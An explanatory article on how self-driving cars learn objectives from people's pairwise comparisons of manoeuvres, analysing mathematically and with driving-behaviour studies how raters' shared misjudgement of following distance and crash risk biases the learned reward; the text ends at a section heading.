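# Learning driving objectives from human comparisons when people misjudge road risk

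## How a car can learn to drive from people's comparisons

A self-driving car needs an objective, a rule that ranks some ways of driving above others. The rule has to trade speed against distance from other vehicles, including in traffic situations that no engineer can list in advance. Engineers can derive such a rule from people's judgments by showing a person two short manoeuvres, recording which one the person thinks is better, repeating this many times and fitting a scoring function to the answers. The car then chooses manoeuvres that score well. Researchers call this preference-based reward learning.

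The people who answer may misjudge what they see. If most of them mistake a dangerous gap for a safe one, the car may learn an objective that favours dangerous gaps. Whether this happens, and how badly, depends first on how the learning method turns their answers into a score.

### Why comparisons

Engineers could instead write the objective by hand or copy it from human driving, but Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) describe problems with both in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. A hand-written objective often leaves out something that becomes important in a new situation, with unintended results. As for copying, Basu and colleagues found in earlier work that people think they want an autonomous car to drive as they do, but actually want a more defensive one. Engineers could also ask people to put a number on each manoeuvre, but people cannot do this reliably, as Bıyık and Sadigh (2018)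 note in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*.

Picking the better of two drives is easier, but each answer gives very little information, so the engineer needs many answers or has to choose the pairs cleverly.

### The procedure, step by step

**The system shows a person two manoeuvres.** Each manoeuvre is a trajectory, which *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) defines as a sequence of states and actions over a fixed time. The states describe where the car is and how it is moving, and the actions are the control inputs at each instant. Both trajectories usually start from the same scene, and the other cars move identically in both, so only the car's own driving differs.

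The person says which manoeuvre is better, and the system records this answer as a comparison. A lay rater has no special training in driving safety, while an expert rater has trained to judge driving against stated safety criteria. Robotics papers use "expert" more loosely. For example, Bıyık and Sadigh write of querying a "human expert", but the term covers anyone who answers.

**Fit a reward model.** A reward model is a function that gives each manoeuvre a score. In the early work it is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance to the next car, and learning means finding the weights. The link between scores and choices is a formula that usually goes by the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

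P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

P is the probability that the rater picks manoeuvre A over manoeuvre B, R(A) and R(B) are their scores, and exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every manoeuvre's score does not change P. The parameter β, which Bıyık calls the rationality coefficient, sets how closely the rater's choices follow the scores. When β is 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either manoeuvre, and as β grows, the rater becomes almost certain to pick the one with the higher score.

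Basu and colleagues estimated β from a pilot study with a few real users, and found an average of 1.6 for plain comparisons. The average rose to 5.65 when users also had to name the feature behind each choice, perhaps because the pairs in that condition differed in fewer respects and were easier to tell apart. If two manoeuvres' scores differ by 0.5, a rater with β = 1.6 picks the better one 69% of the time, and a rater with β = 5.65 picks it about 94% of the time.

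Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Suppose an engineer is considering two sets of weights, one cautious and one hasty, and thinks them equally likely. The cautious weights score manoeuvre B 0.5 higher than manoeuvre A, while the hasty weights score A 0.5 higher than B. The rater picks B. With β = 1.6, that answer has probability 0.69 under the cautious weights and 0.31 under the hasty ones, so the odds become about 2.2 to 1 in favour of the cautious weights. After five such answers, the odds are about 55 to 1. The simulator studies do this for a whole distribution of possible weights. Larger systems use gradient descent to adjust the reward model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the same formula in this way to pairs of driving trajectories.

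The parameter β accounts for slips that are as likely to go one way as the other, given the scores and the pair. It does not account for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, and the effect of such a mistake on the fitted reward has to be worked out mathematically.

**Train or select a planner.** The planner is the part of the driving system that chooses the car's path and speed. The simplest version generates many candidate trajectories and takes the one with the highest score. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) picked the best of 10,000. Newer systems more often start from a driving model that already works and fine-tune it on preferences, as in *VL-DPO* (2026). *Controllable Generative Trajectory Prediction via Weak Preference Alignment* (2025) lists direct preference optimisation among the successors to the older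 method, which learns an explicit reward model first. Direct preference optimisation trains on the compared pairs themselves, so errors in the pairs reach the planner more directly and engineers have no separate score to inspect.

In this literature, "preference" data can come from people or from automated scoring. Some recent datasets, such as the one behind *DriveCritic* (2025), contain human choices between trajectories. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), however, an offline evaluator scores the candidate trajectories and fixed thresholds sort them into groups. Human misperception can affect such a system only indirectly, for instance through the human driving data it was trained on.

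### What the early simulator studies found

The first driving studies of this kind are small and old by the field's standards, but every part of their method is easy to see, so they are good studies to check for problems.

Basu and colleagues wrote seven features by hand: the car's closeness to the centre of its lane, its closeness to the road's edge, its alignment with the road, its distance from other cars, its speed, whether it kept to the right-hand lane, and whether it reversed. They then prepared a pool of 7,000 pairs from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic scenes. Because they had already excluded some reward functions for safety, such as those that encouraged the car to crash, the raters did not have sole control over the car's objective.

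Ten students, each with at least a year of driving experience, then answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons in which they also named the decisive feature. The researchers fitted one reward function to each set of answers and let the participants choose between the resulting manoeuvres in ten test scenes. Participants preferred the manoeuvre based on the answers with named features 74% of the time.

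That is a fair test of whether the method recovers what a person wants, but it doesn't test safety. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they used this test because a real person's true reward is inside their head, and the researchers could only ask the person again. A participant who judged distances poorly would have counted the method as successful for reproducing that poor judgment.

Bıyık and Sadigh ran their study in a two-dimensional driving simulator with four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. Ten users answered 150 queries each. The researchers' main concern was time, as computing one highly informative pair took 79.2 seconds on average in the driving task. Producing pairs in batches cut this to about 5.5 seconds. They found that 70 queries were enough for safe and sensible driving in their scenario, but they fixed the speed and let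 the system optimise only the steering. The following distance that the learned weights would have produced is therefore unknown.

Most users had very similar weights. Two differed on collision avoidance, one because they preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other because they mistook some collisions for near-misses, which they thought could be acceptable if the car kept its speed. According to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), a later version of the work, the researchers had told users to aim for safe and efficient driving, and none had tried the simulator before.

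Bıyık and Sadigh suggest that the two users' weights can correspond to a more aggressive driving style. That may be right for the first user, although leaving the road can also kill. It seems at best half right for the second, because that user had partly misread the picture.

Neither weight shows which of the two happened, because a user could get a low value for collision avoidance either by caring less about collisions or by failing to see them. Two people out of ten is also weak evidence, and their learned weights were more uncertain than the other users'.

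The choice of pairs also matters. Katz and colleagues, using the same simulator, point out that a search for the most informative pair can produce absurd ones, such as a comparison between a car that repeatedly hits its neighbour and one that leaves the road and reverses. They showed each of 15 licensed drivers 100 pairs that were more realistic, and trained a small neural network to learn one extra feature from the answers. With this feature, the model predicted choices better for all but one driver, by 2 to 21%. The best trajectories also varied between drivers, whereas they had been almost identical for nearly everyone with hand-written features alone. A more flexible reward model thus captures more of what is particular to each rater, and there is no reason to expect it to capture their tastes but not their errors.

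### Time headway and time to collision

Researchers need a measure of risk that does not depend on the rater to tell whether the rater has misjudged a manoeuvre. Crashes are too rare to measure the risk of a single manoeuvre, so researchers use substitutes computed from positions and speeds. Two of these are common in the literature.

Time headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a gap of 45 m is a headway of 1.5 seconds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the rate at which the gap shrinks. If the car ahead is travelling at 25 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the same 45 m gap gives 9 seconds to collision if both vehicles hold their speed and path.

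| Own speed | Speed of car ahead | Gap | Time headway | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 45 m | 1.5 s | 9 s |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 15 m | 0.5 s | none, as the gap is constant |
| 30 m/s | 10 m/s | 60 m | 2 s | 3 s |

The second row shows tailgating. No collision is imminent, but the follower is only half a second behind if the car ahead brakes hard. In the third row, the headway looks comfortable, but the driver must act at once. A rater who looks only at distance would notice the danger at 15 m but miss it at 60 m.

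Studies define headway differently, so their numbers may not be directly comparable. Highway engineers often measure it from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, while human-factors researchers often measure it from the back of the lead vehicle to the front of the follower. In an example from Green's *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate*, a 1.0-second gap at 96 km/h becomes 1.17 seconds under the engineers' definition, which includes the lead car's 4.7 m length.

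### Objective risk, perceived risk and risk tolerance

Objective risk is the probability of a crash, weighted by its severity, as estimated from physics or crash data. Perceived risk is how dangerous the situation seems to a person, and calibration is how closely the two agree. Risk tolerance is how much objective risk a person would accept for a given benefit if they judged the risk correctly.

Suppose two drivers are stuck behind a tractor on a country road, with a car approaching in the distance, and overtaking now carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a head-on crash. The first driver thinks the chance is 1 in a million and overtakes, but she would wait if she knew the true figure. The second driver knows the figure and overtakes anyway because he is late for a flight. She is poorly calibrated, while he is well calibrated but has a higher tolerance for risk. If they compared a clip of a car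 overtaking in this scene with a clip of it waiting, both would choose overtaking.

Hunter (2002), in *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, distinguished risk perception from risk tolerance because researchers often confound them. Hunter treats perception as a cognitive skill, which can fail when a person underrates the situation or overrates their own ability, and tolerance as closer to a personality trait that also depends on the goal. Slightly over 400 pilots completed all the exercises online, and their scores for perception and tolerance were only mildly related. Perception had a small but significant correlation with the hazardous events that pilots reported from their own flying, while tolerance had none. Because the participants were volunteers describing themselves, and were pilots, the correlations may not be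 the same size for drivers. But the result counts against inferring a person's risk tolerance from their risk perception, or the reverse.

In *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, Huang, Yang and Hu (2025) attribute the mismatch between perceived and objective risk to limited attention and working memory, because drivers cannot take in everything around them. They had 20 licensed drivers continuously rate video clips of traffic from no risk to high risk, and accepted a rating as a true label only if enough participants agreed on it. This rule is sensible for predicting how risky a scene feels, but it would be a poor filter for safety labels because it would accept any error that everyone shares.

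The distinction between misjudging risk and tolerating it therefore matters when many people's choices are combined into one car's objective. If some raters overestimate a gap in traffic and others underestimate it, adding more raters will help. If most of them overestimate it, adding more only makes the engineer more confident in the wrong weight. When raters differ in how much risk they tolerate, someone has to decide whose tolerance the car should follow, and that decision also affects the driver of the oncoming car, who had no say in it.

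Bıyık warns that a single reward function fails to encode the preferences of people with different objectives, and fits a mixture of several instead. A mixture can separate hurried drivers' answers from patient drivers' answers, but an engineer cannot tell from it which group has judged the gap correctly. If both groups misjudge the gap in the same way, every component of the mixture will contain the error.

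## Mathematical analysis of how misjudged risk enters the learned objective

A mistake that most raters share passes into the reward model, and a short calculation gives its size. Following another car is the simplest case because the planner chooses only the headway. The example below uses invented parameters.

### A car-following example

Suppose the true value of following at a headway of h seconds is

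U(h) = −a·h − C·p(h), where p(h) = p0·exp(−k·h)

Here, a is the cost of each extra second of headway, for instance because other drivers cut into the gap. C is the cost of a crash, and p(h) is the probability of a crash at headway h. This probability is p0 at zero headway and falls as headway grows, at a rate set by k. With k = 2, every additional 0.35 seconds of headway halves the risk.

Lengthening the headway adds a cost of a per second of headway and reduces the expected crash cost by C·k·p(h) per second. These are equal at the best headway, so the crash risk there is a/(C·k). Suppose raters perceive the risk as b·p(h), with b below 1. They balance the same cost against a saving that looks smaller, so they prefer the headway at which the true risk is a/(b·C·k), which is 1/b times the risk at the best headway. Because risk falls exponentially with headway, their preferred headway is shorter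 than the best headway by ln(1/b)/k.

Let a = 1, k = 2 and C·p0 be about 27.3, which puts the true optimum at 2.0 seconds. If raters perceive only a quarter of the real risk, they prefer 2.0 + ln(0.25)/2, or about 1.31 seconds, where a crash is four times as likely as at 2.0 seconds.

| b | Learned headway | Crash risk relative to the true optimum | Loss in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.69 s | 0.25 | 0.32 |
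| 2 | 2.35 s | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.00 s | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.95 s | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 s | 2 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 1.31 s | 4 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 s | 10 | 3.35 |

Since a = 1, the last column is in seconds of headway, so a loss of 0.81 is as bad as keeping an extra 0.81 seconds of headway with no safety benefit. Small errors cause almost no loss, because near the optimum the convenience of a shorter gap nearly offsets the added risk. Losses are much larger for large errors, and underrating risk fourfold is worse than overrating it fourfold.

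A small change in headway can produce a large change in risk. If k were 4, the same raters would shorten the headway by only 0.35 seconds, but the crash risk would still be four times higher. An engineer who only checked that the learned headway looked reasonable could easily miss the increase in risk.

### Why more raters do not help

With β = 1, accurate raters choose a 2.0-second following gap over a 1.31-second gap 69% of the time, while the biased raters choose the 1.31-second gap 58% of the time. Because the planner maximises the score, even this small majority can make the car follow at 1.31 seconds on every trip.

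With more answers, the majority reflects the raters' bias more reliably. A majority of 101 biased raters favours the shorter headway about 95% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always does. The random error in the learned headway shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, but the shift of ln(b)/k does not depend on that number. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives an error bound with the same two parts, a sampling error and a term for false beliefs, but in that paper the false beliefs are the learner's, not the rater's.

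### Misperception or tolerance

The raters' choices depend on C and b only through their product. A rater who puts the full cost C on a crash but perceives a quarter of the risk will answer every question with the same probabilities as a rater who sees the risk correctly and puts a quarter of the cost on a crash. The right headway is 2.0 seconds for the first rater and, if nobody else's safety counts, 1.31 seconds for the second. The engineer cannot determine from any number of comparisons which rater gave the answers.

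Knowing the true crash risk p(h) does not solve this either, because the fitted weight on p(h) is still C·b. Comparing situations helps a little, but it shows only how b changes between them, and it requires an assumption about C that must come from somewhere other than the raters' comparisons. For example, if the fitted weight is half as large in fog as in clear weather, and the engineer assumes that a crash is equally bad in both, then b must also be half as large in fog.

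The problem extends beyond headway. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives a one-line version of the proof. For any goal, one can imagine a person who ignores that goal and behaves exactly as observed. A driver who keeps a safe distance may be trying to avoid crashes and succeeding, or trying to crash and failing. Both accounts fit the driving equally well, and only prior knowledge about people rules out the second.

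Risk researchers have argued for decades over whether lay people are wrong when they judge risks differently from experts. In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked lay people and experts to rank the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The experts put motor vehicles first and nuclear power twentieth, while members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first and motor vehicles second. The experts' judgments closely followed annual deaths. Lay judgments also reflected how dreaded, unfamiliar or uncontrollable a hazard was and whether it could kill many people at once. Slovic held that these concerns are legitimate and that a count of deaths leaves them out, so a lay person who disagrees with the experts is not necessarily wrong.

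The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reviewing Slovic's work in 2002, replied that many of these departures are plain mistakes, such as neglecting probability when an outcome is frightening or overlooking the benefits of a hazardous activity. A year earlier, Gene Rowe and George Wright had reviewed the studies comparing experts with lay people and found little evidence that experts judged risk more accurately.

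Slovic and Sunstein can both be right about driving because they are largely discussing different terms of the formula. A passenger in an automated car has no control over it and may reasonably want more distance than they would keep when driving themselves, which is a reason for a higher C. It does not justify a rater's belief that a gap carries a risk of one in a million when the risk is four in a million. To distinguish the two in practice, one can check whether the rater would choose differently after learning the true figure, though people can also misuse a correct figure. Where experts lack good crash data for a manoeuvre, Rowe and Wright's doubts apply, and the expert's estimate may have its own b.

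### Two clips without a crash

Clips of driving contain very little information about crash risk. Suppose a clip of a car following another with a 2.0-second gap has a one in a million chance of ending in a crash, and a clip with a 1.31-second gap has a four in a million chance. A rater who watches one of each will almost certainly see two uneventful drives. Even 1,000 crash-free clips of the same manoeuvre would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a crash risk above about 3 in 1,000 per clip. The rater's sense of danger therefore has to come from what they already believe about short gaps.

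In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give a reason why comparisons might avoid the problem. People who demonstrate a task must predict what their actions will lead to, so a false belief about the world distorts what they do. People who compare two finished trajectories can see what happened, so they don't need to predict anything.

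That is correct if raters judge only what happened, but then they have no reason to prefer the longer headway in crash-free clips. Both crash costs are zero, and the rater picks the shorter headway for convenience, which amounts to setting b to 0. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard preference model makes this assumption and leaves out what could have happened during a risky action or just after the clip ends. In their example, a car takes a short road along a cliff edge. The clip looks better than one of a long detour, but a car that has learned to imitate it imperfectly may go over the edge.

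If raters do imagine what could have happened, their beliefs about risk and about the car's ability again affect their comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues' argument works best for a different set of clips, in which some drives end in crashes. Raters could then judge how bad a crash is compared with a delay, which gives C, and a simulator could supply the probability p(h).

### Which direction theory predicts

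So far b has been below 1 by assumption. Theories of choice under risk do not agree that it should be.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from people's choices between gambles, includes a formula for how people weight probabilities. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use it to predict drivers:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

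When g is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. With g = 0.69, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate for losses, people treat a 5% chance as if it were about 11%, and a one in a million chance as if it were about 72 in a million. In the car-following example, if a headway of 2.0 seconds carries a one in a million risk, raters who weight risk this way would want about 4.8 seconds. The formula was not meant for probabilities that small, so the 4.8-second result shows only the direction of the effect and how large it could be.

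Kwon and colleagues found this kind of caution. They asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light turned yellow. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would mean a late fee. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was then the better bet. A model with prospect-theory weighting predicted these choices much better than one that treated people as merely noisy. In the fitted model, drivers overestimated the chance of a red light.

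The separation of b from C in this study depends on the stated fines. Running a red light can also kill someone, and a participant who considered this was using a higher C than the researchers assumed. Participants also learned the risk by reading about it rather than by driving through the junction. Some questions gave it as "5%", and others said that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars.

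Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who read the odds of a gamble chose as if they overweighted rare outcomes, while people who learned the odds by sampling outcomes chose as if they underweighted them. Part of the reason is that small samples often miss rare outcomes. Someone who samples seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of seeing no loss.

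Driving is an extreme case of this. At the risks assumed above, a driver who has followed other cars 10,000 times at 1.31 seconds behind has a 96% chance of never having crashed, compared with 99% for a driver who stayed 2.0 seconds behind. Nearly all of the first group have learned that their habit is safe. The few who crashed have reason to think it is dangerous, perhaps too strongly, but they are a small part of any panel of raters.

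The research on experience seems more relevant to lay raters who watch clips and rely on their own years of driving. It suggests a b below 1 for everyday risks such as short headways. Printing crash probabilities beside the clips might push b above 1. Neither body of research used pairs of driving clips, so the prediction needs testing on drivers.

### When small errors stay small

In the car-following example, a slightly wrong b gives a slightly wrong headway. Researchers disagree about whether small errors have only small effects in reward learning generally. Most of the mathematics concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their actions rather than their comparisons.

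Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, even an arbitrarily small error in the engineer's model of the person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. They prove this by constructing a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model only at the actions in the dataset, a case they say is unlikely in practice.

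The encouraging result is that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. It holds if behaviour responds smoothly and consistently to the reward, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. The car-following example fits this rough version of the condition, since a higher C always makes the longer of two headways more attractive.

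Hong and colleagues then apply the bound to people with false beliefs about the results of their actions. In simulated grid worlds, an agent had a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, and the simulated person underestimated that chance. Such a person heads past dangerous squares for a distant prize when a nearer one would be wiser. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the misjudgement, without sudden jumps. Recorded play from ten people in a moon-landing game showed the same pattern.

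The guarantee is weak for rare crashes, however, because the bound multiplies the error in the believed probabilities by the largest possible reward or penalty, which in driving is the cost of a crash. The bound also divides by (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, this division makes the bound 10,000 times larger. The true error may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

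Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters, although two rewards can be close on that measure and still rank behaviours in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that only one reward fits the data best. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two rewards rank all behaviours identically. If the engineer is wrong by any amount about the probabilities the person believes in, the error on this measure cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which is already very large.

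Suppose, for example, that a driver believes following closely has a one in a million chance of ending in a crash, when the true chance is four in a million. We add a reward of 1 for each close follow without a crash and a penalty of 999,999 for each one with a crash. The two cancel exactly by the driver's estimate, so the driver behaves as before. At the true odds, they add up to an expected loss of 3 per close follow. If both are multiplied by a thousand, the driver still behaves as before, but the expected loss is 3,000. The added term therefore cannot be inferred from the driver's behaviour, although it can have a large effect on a planner that uses the correct probabilities.

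The car-following formula cannot include such a term, because it allows a crash penalty but no offsetting bonus. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards in this way might avoid the worst results, provided the true reward is still among those allowed. Hong and colleagues' optimism therefore seems more appropriate for a reward model with a few hand-written features, and Skalse and Abate's warning for a large neural network that can represent almost any reward. Comparisons that include actual crashes would also help, because the rater would then react to the crash itself instead of an expectation about it.

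Dandekar and colleagues' analysis comes closer to the comparison setting. They assume error-free answers, clips one step long and a policy that treats every situation separately. Under those conditions, if a rater misjudges the value of one action by d, the trained policy loses at most d/(1 − γ) in expected return, and it loses nothing unless the misjudgement changes which action ranks highest. Neural networks don't treat situations separately, so an error about one gap in traffic can spread to similar gaps.

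### Errors in β, unseen options and other kinds of feedback

Skalse and Abate report that a wrong β does not change how the inferred reward ranks behaviours, so lowering β cannot correct for an error that raters share. In the car-following example, the formula for the learned headway does not contain β.

β matters more when there are few answers. Ghosal and colleagues show that setting it too high makes the learner overconfident in people's mistakes, while setting it too low does less harm. In their simulations of people demonstrating a task, fitting β to data improved the inferred reward when people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment of an experience. Fitting β did not help when people overrated the chance of good outcomes, the error most similar to having b below 1.

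Errors also arise when a person never considered one of the options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they did not notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like paying more. In simulations, the effect of such mistakes about the person's options ranged from none on average to the robot inferring the opposite of the truth. The worst cases occurred when the options the person considered did not include the best one and only partly overlapped with those the robot assumed.

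Comparisons mostly avoid uncertainty about which options a person considered, because the options are the two clips on the screen. But in recorded driving, a driver who stays behind a lorry may never have noticed that the next lane was free. A planner trained first on such recordings and then on comparisons can pick up an error from each.

### Learning the bias, or making use of it

An engineer could try to learn b together with the reward. Shah and colleagues did this for simulated people with several biases, including over- and underconfidence about risk. To get around the impossibility proof, they assumed that a person errs in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the goal is known in some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning. Learning the bias this way could work better than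 assuming the wrong one, but the network planned much less accurately than an exact method, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning the bias.

Narrower methods have done better. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes an algorithm that learns a user's mistaken beliefs about how a system responds to their actions. In simulation, accounting for those beliefs recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, whereas the standard method failed. People's errors may also change as they gain practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the engineer knows only that the person's average performance approaches the best possible, the engineer can in general infer at most the person's preferred action in each state. The engineer cannot infer how much worse the other actions are, and a planner needs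 that information to trade a delay against a risk.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) argue in *Human irrationality* that a bias can be useful if the learner knows about it. They simulated people with eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality in small random decision problems. Seven could make the person's goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did, and simulated people who were too optimistic about their chances gave the best results. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses modelled on prospect theory.

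Chan and colleagues show how this can happen in a merging task. They gave simulated drivers one of four objectives, which differed in the weight placed on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner could infer almost nothing about their objective. Those who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough. Because this bad driving varied with the objective, it removed about half of the learner's uncertainty.

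Misjudged headway has no such benefit. If the engineer knows that b is 0.25, dividing the fitted weight by 0.25 recovers C. But biased raters respond less to differences in risk, so with the pair of 2.0 and 1.31 seconds, the engineer would need about 14 times as many answers as from accurate raters to estimate C equally well. The engineer could avoid needing the extra answers by showing headways 0.69 seconds shorter. Biased raters would then perceive the same risks that accurate raters perceive in the original pair, so a known b would neither harm nor improve the estimate.

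Chan and colleagues also found that treating biased people as merely noisy could be worse than keeping the initial guess and learning nothing from their behaviour. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough to improve on the initial guess, even with the size of the bias wrong. A partly correct assumption also helps with headway. An engineer who assumed b = 0.5 when it was really 0.25 would end up with a headway of 1.65 seconds and twice the optimal risk, instead of four times the optimal risk without a correction. But if b were really 2, the same correction would make an overcautious car even more cautious. The engineer therefore needs to know at least the direction of the error, which has to come from measurements of how drivers judge gaps and speeds.

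## Experiments on how drivers judge gaps, speed and closing time

Drivers tend to overestimate their time headway to the vehicle ahead, which makes them bolder, but they also tend to underestimate how long a distant vehicle will take to reach them, which makes them more cautious. In nearly all of the experiments, people drove, estimated a quantity or rated how risky a situation felt, rather than choosing between two clips, so applying the results to comparisons requires an extra inference.

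### The gaps that drivers call safe

In *Minimum and comfortable driving headways* (2001), Taieb-Maimon and Shinar had drivers follow another car on a real road at 50 to 100 km/h. They asked them to keep a "minimum safe distance", and then a comfortable, normal distance with no intention of overtaking. Hutchinson's *Tailgating* (2008) reports that the median choices were 0.7 seconds for the minimum distance and 1.0 second for the comfortable one, and that they did not vary with speed. At 100 km/h, 0.7 seconds is a gap of about 19 m.

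Hutchinson gives a test of whether such a gap is safe. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can, and the follower brakes equally hard after a reaction time. Both cars need the same distance to stop once braking, so the follower loses ground only while reacting. The follower therefore avoids a crash as long as the headway is longer than the reaction time.

Suppose a follower at 100 km/h has a headway of 0.7 seconds and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, and both cars brake at 7 m/s². The follower hits the car in front at a relative speed of 38 km/h, about a second after starting to brake. With a headway of 2.0 seconds, the follower stops with about 14 m to spare.

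Taieb-Maimon and Shinar found that a significant portion of their drivers kept unsafe headways given drivers' reaction times. When trying to keep a safe distance, half the drivers kept a headway of 0.7 seconds or less, so they would have had to start braking within 0.7 seconds of the car ahead. Simple reactions are often that fast, but Hutchinson notes that reactions involving a decision commonly take 2 or 3 seconds, and that a 1973 American road-design standard allows 2.5 seconds.

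The drivers' minimum headways also had no significant relationship with their reaction times, measured while they were fully attentive and ready to brake, so slower reactors were not leaving extra room. This weakens the argument that drivers keep short gaps because they are skilled, although *Prefered time headway in car-following and individual differences in perceptual-motor skills* offers some support for it. Among its 18 simulator drivers, those who preferred short headways steered more accurately, held a steadier distance and adjusted their braking more closely to the time to collision. Even if close followers are more skilled, a planner trained on their comparisons learns their preferred gap but not their skill. The planner's own reaction time and brakes should determine its headway.

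Asking drivers for the minimum *safe* distance also helps to separate misjudged risk from risk tolerance, which comparisons alone cannot do. A driver who then keeps a gap of 0.7 seconds probably believes it is safe. The separation is imperfect because some drivers may have read "safe" as "safe enough for me", but the result is better evidence of misjudgement than any record of ordinary traffic.

The belief could come from ordinary traffic. Hutchinson lists a median gap of about 1 second on a British motorway, while the most common gap was 0.8 seconds on American freeways and 0.5 seconds on a French motorway. People who follow this closely usually arrive safely, as do the drivers around them. In *Prevalence and Perception of Following Too Close in Queensland* (2017), most of 495 surveyed drivers believed they kept safe distances, but about 3 million measurements on the road contradicted this.

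Brackstone, Waterson and McDonald (2009), in *Determinants of Following Headway in Congested Traffic*, found that drivers followed trucks more closely than cars. They recorded six drivers in an instrumented car on British roads, along with 123 drivers who happened to follow it. A loaded truck usually can't brake as sharply as a car, so a slightly shorter gap may be reasonable, but a truck also makes it harder to see and react to the traffic in front of it. The study also found that the same driver's headway varied from day to day. More comparisons would average out this kind of variation.

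### Why an earlier experiment found longer gaps

In a track experiment reported by Colbourn, Brown and Copeman in 1978, drivers kept about 2 seconds behind the car in front, which was enough to stop in time under ideal conditions. Experienced drivers left much the same gap as novices.

The setting is probably one reason for the difference. On a track, nobody cuts into a long gap or tailgates, so drivers lose almost nothing by keeping a long headway. This cannot easily explain the whole difference, because in the car-following example with k = 2, the penalty on headway would have to be about 13 times lower on the track to lengthen the preferred headway from 0.7 to 2.0 seconds. Drivers on a track may also expect the experimenter's car to brake suddenly.

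People also drive differently when they know they are being measured. Stam (2013) tested 22 drivers in a simulator and on a public motorway for a master's thesis, *Headway Performance in the University of Twente Driving Simulator*. When asked to follow as they normally would, the drivers often kept a gap of 2 to 3 seconds. On the way to the test section, before the trials began, they had often kept 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, like the traffic around them. Stam presents this as an anecdotal observation, but it suggests that asking people to drive normally can roughly double the gap. Taieb-Maimon and Shinar's drivers also knew about the experiment and still kept short headways, so being watched explains at most part of the longer gaps.

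A more recent simulator experiment produced a result closer to the 2001 one. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Ramkhalawansingh and Trick asked 48 young drivers to follow a car at 75 to 80 km/h. Half received the minimum-safe instruction and half received the two-second rule, in which drivers count two seconds between the car ahead passing a roadside marker and their own car reaching it. Fully licensed drivers averaged headways below 2 seconds under both instructions, and learners kept longer headways.

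The researchers suggest that drivers learn from experience that they can follow closely without consequences. That fits the argument that people who learn from their own driving underweight rare crashes, but the groups differed in other ways. Twenty of the 24 licensed drivers were men, compared with nine of the 24 learners, and the learners were younger.

An engineer can't be sure from these results which headway lay raters will favour. A rater who imagines being late for work may choose a gap of about 1 second, but the same rater may choose 2 or 3 seconds if the task feels like a driving test. The instructions given with the clips could therefore shift the learned headway as much as a large error in perceived risk would.

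### Opposite errors in seconds and metres

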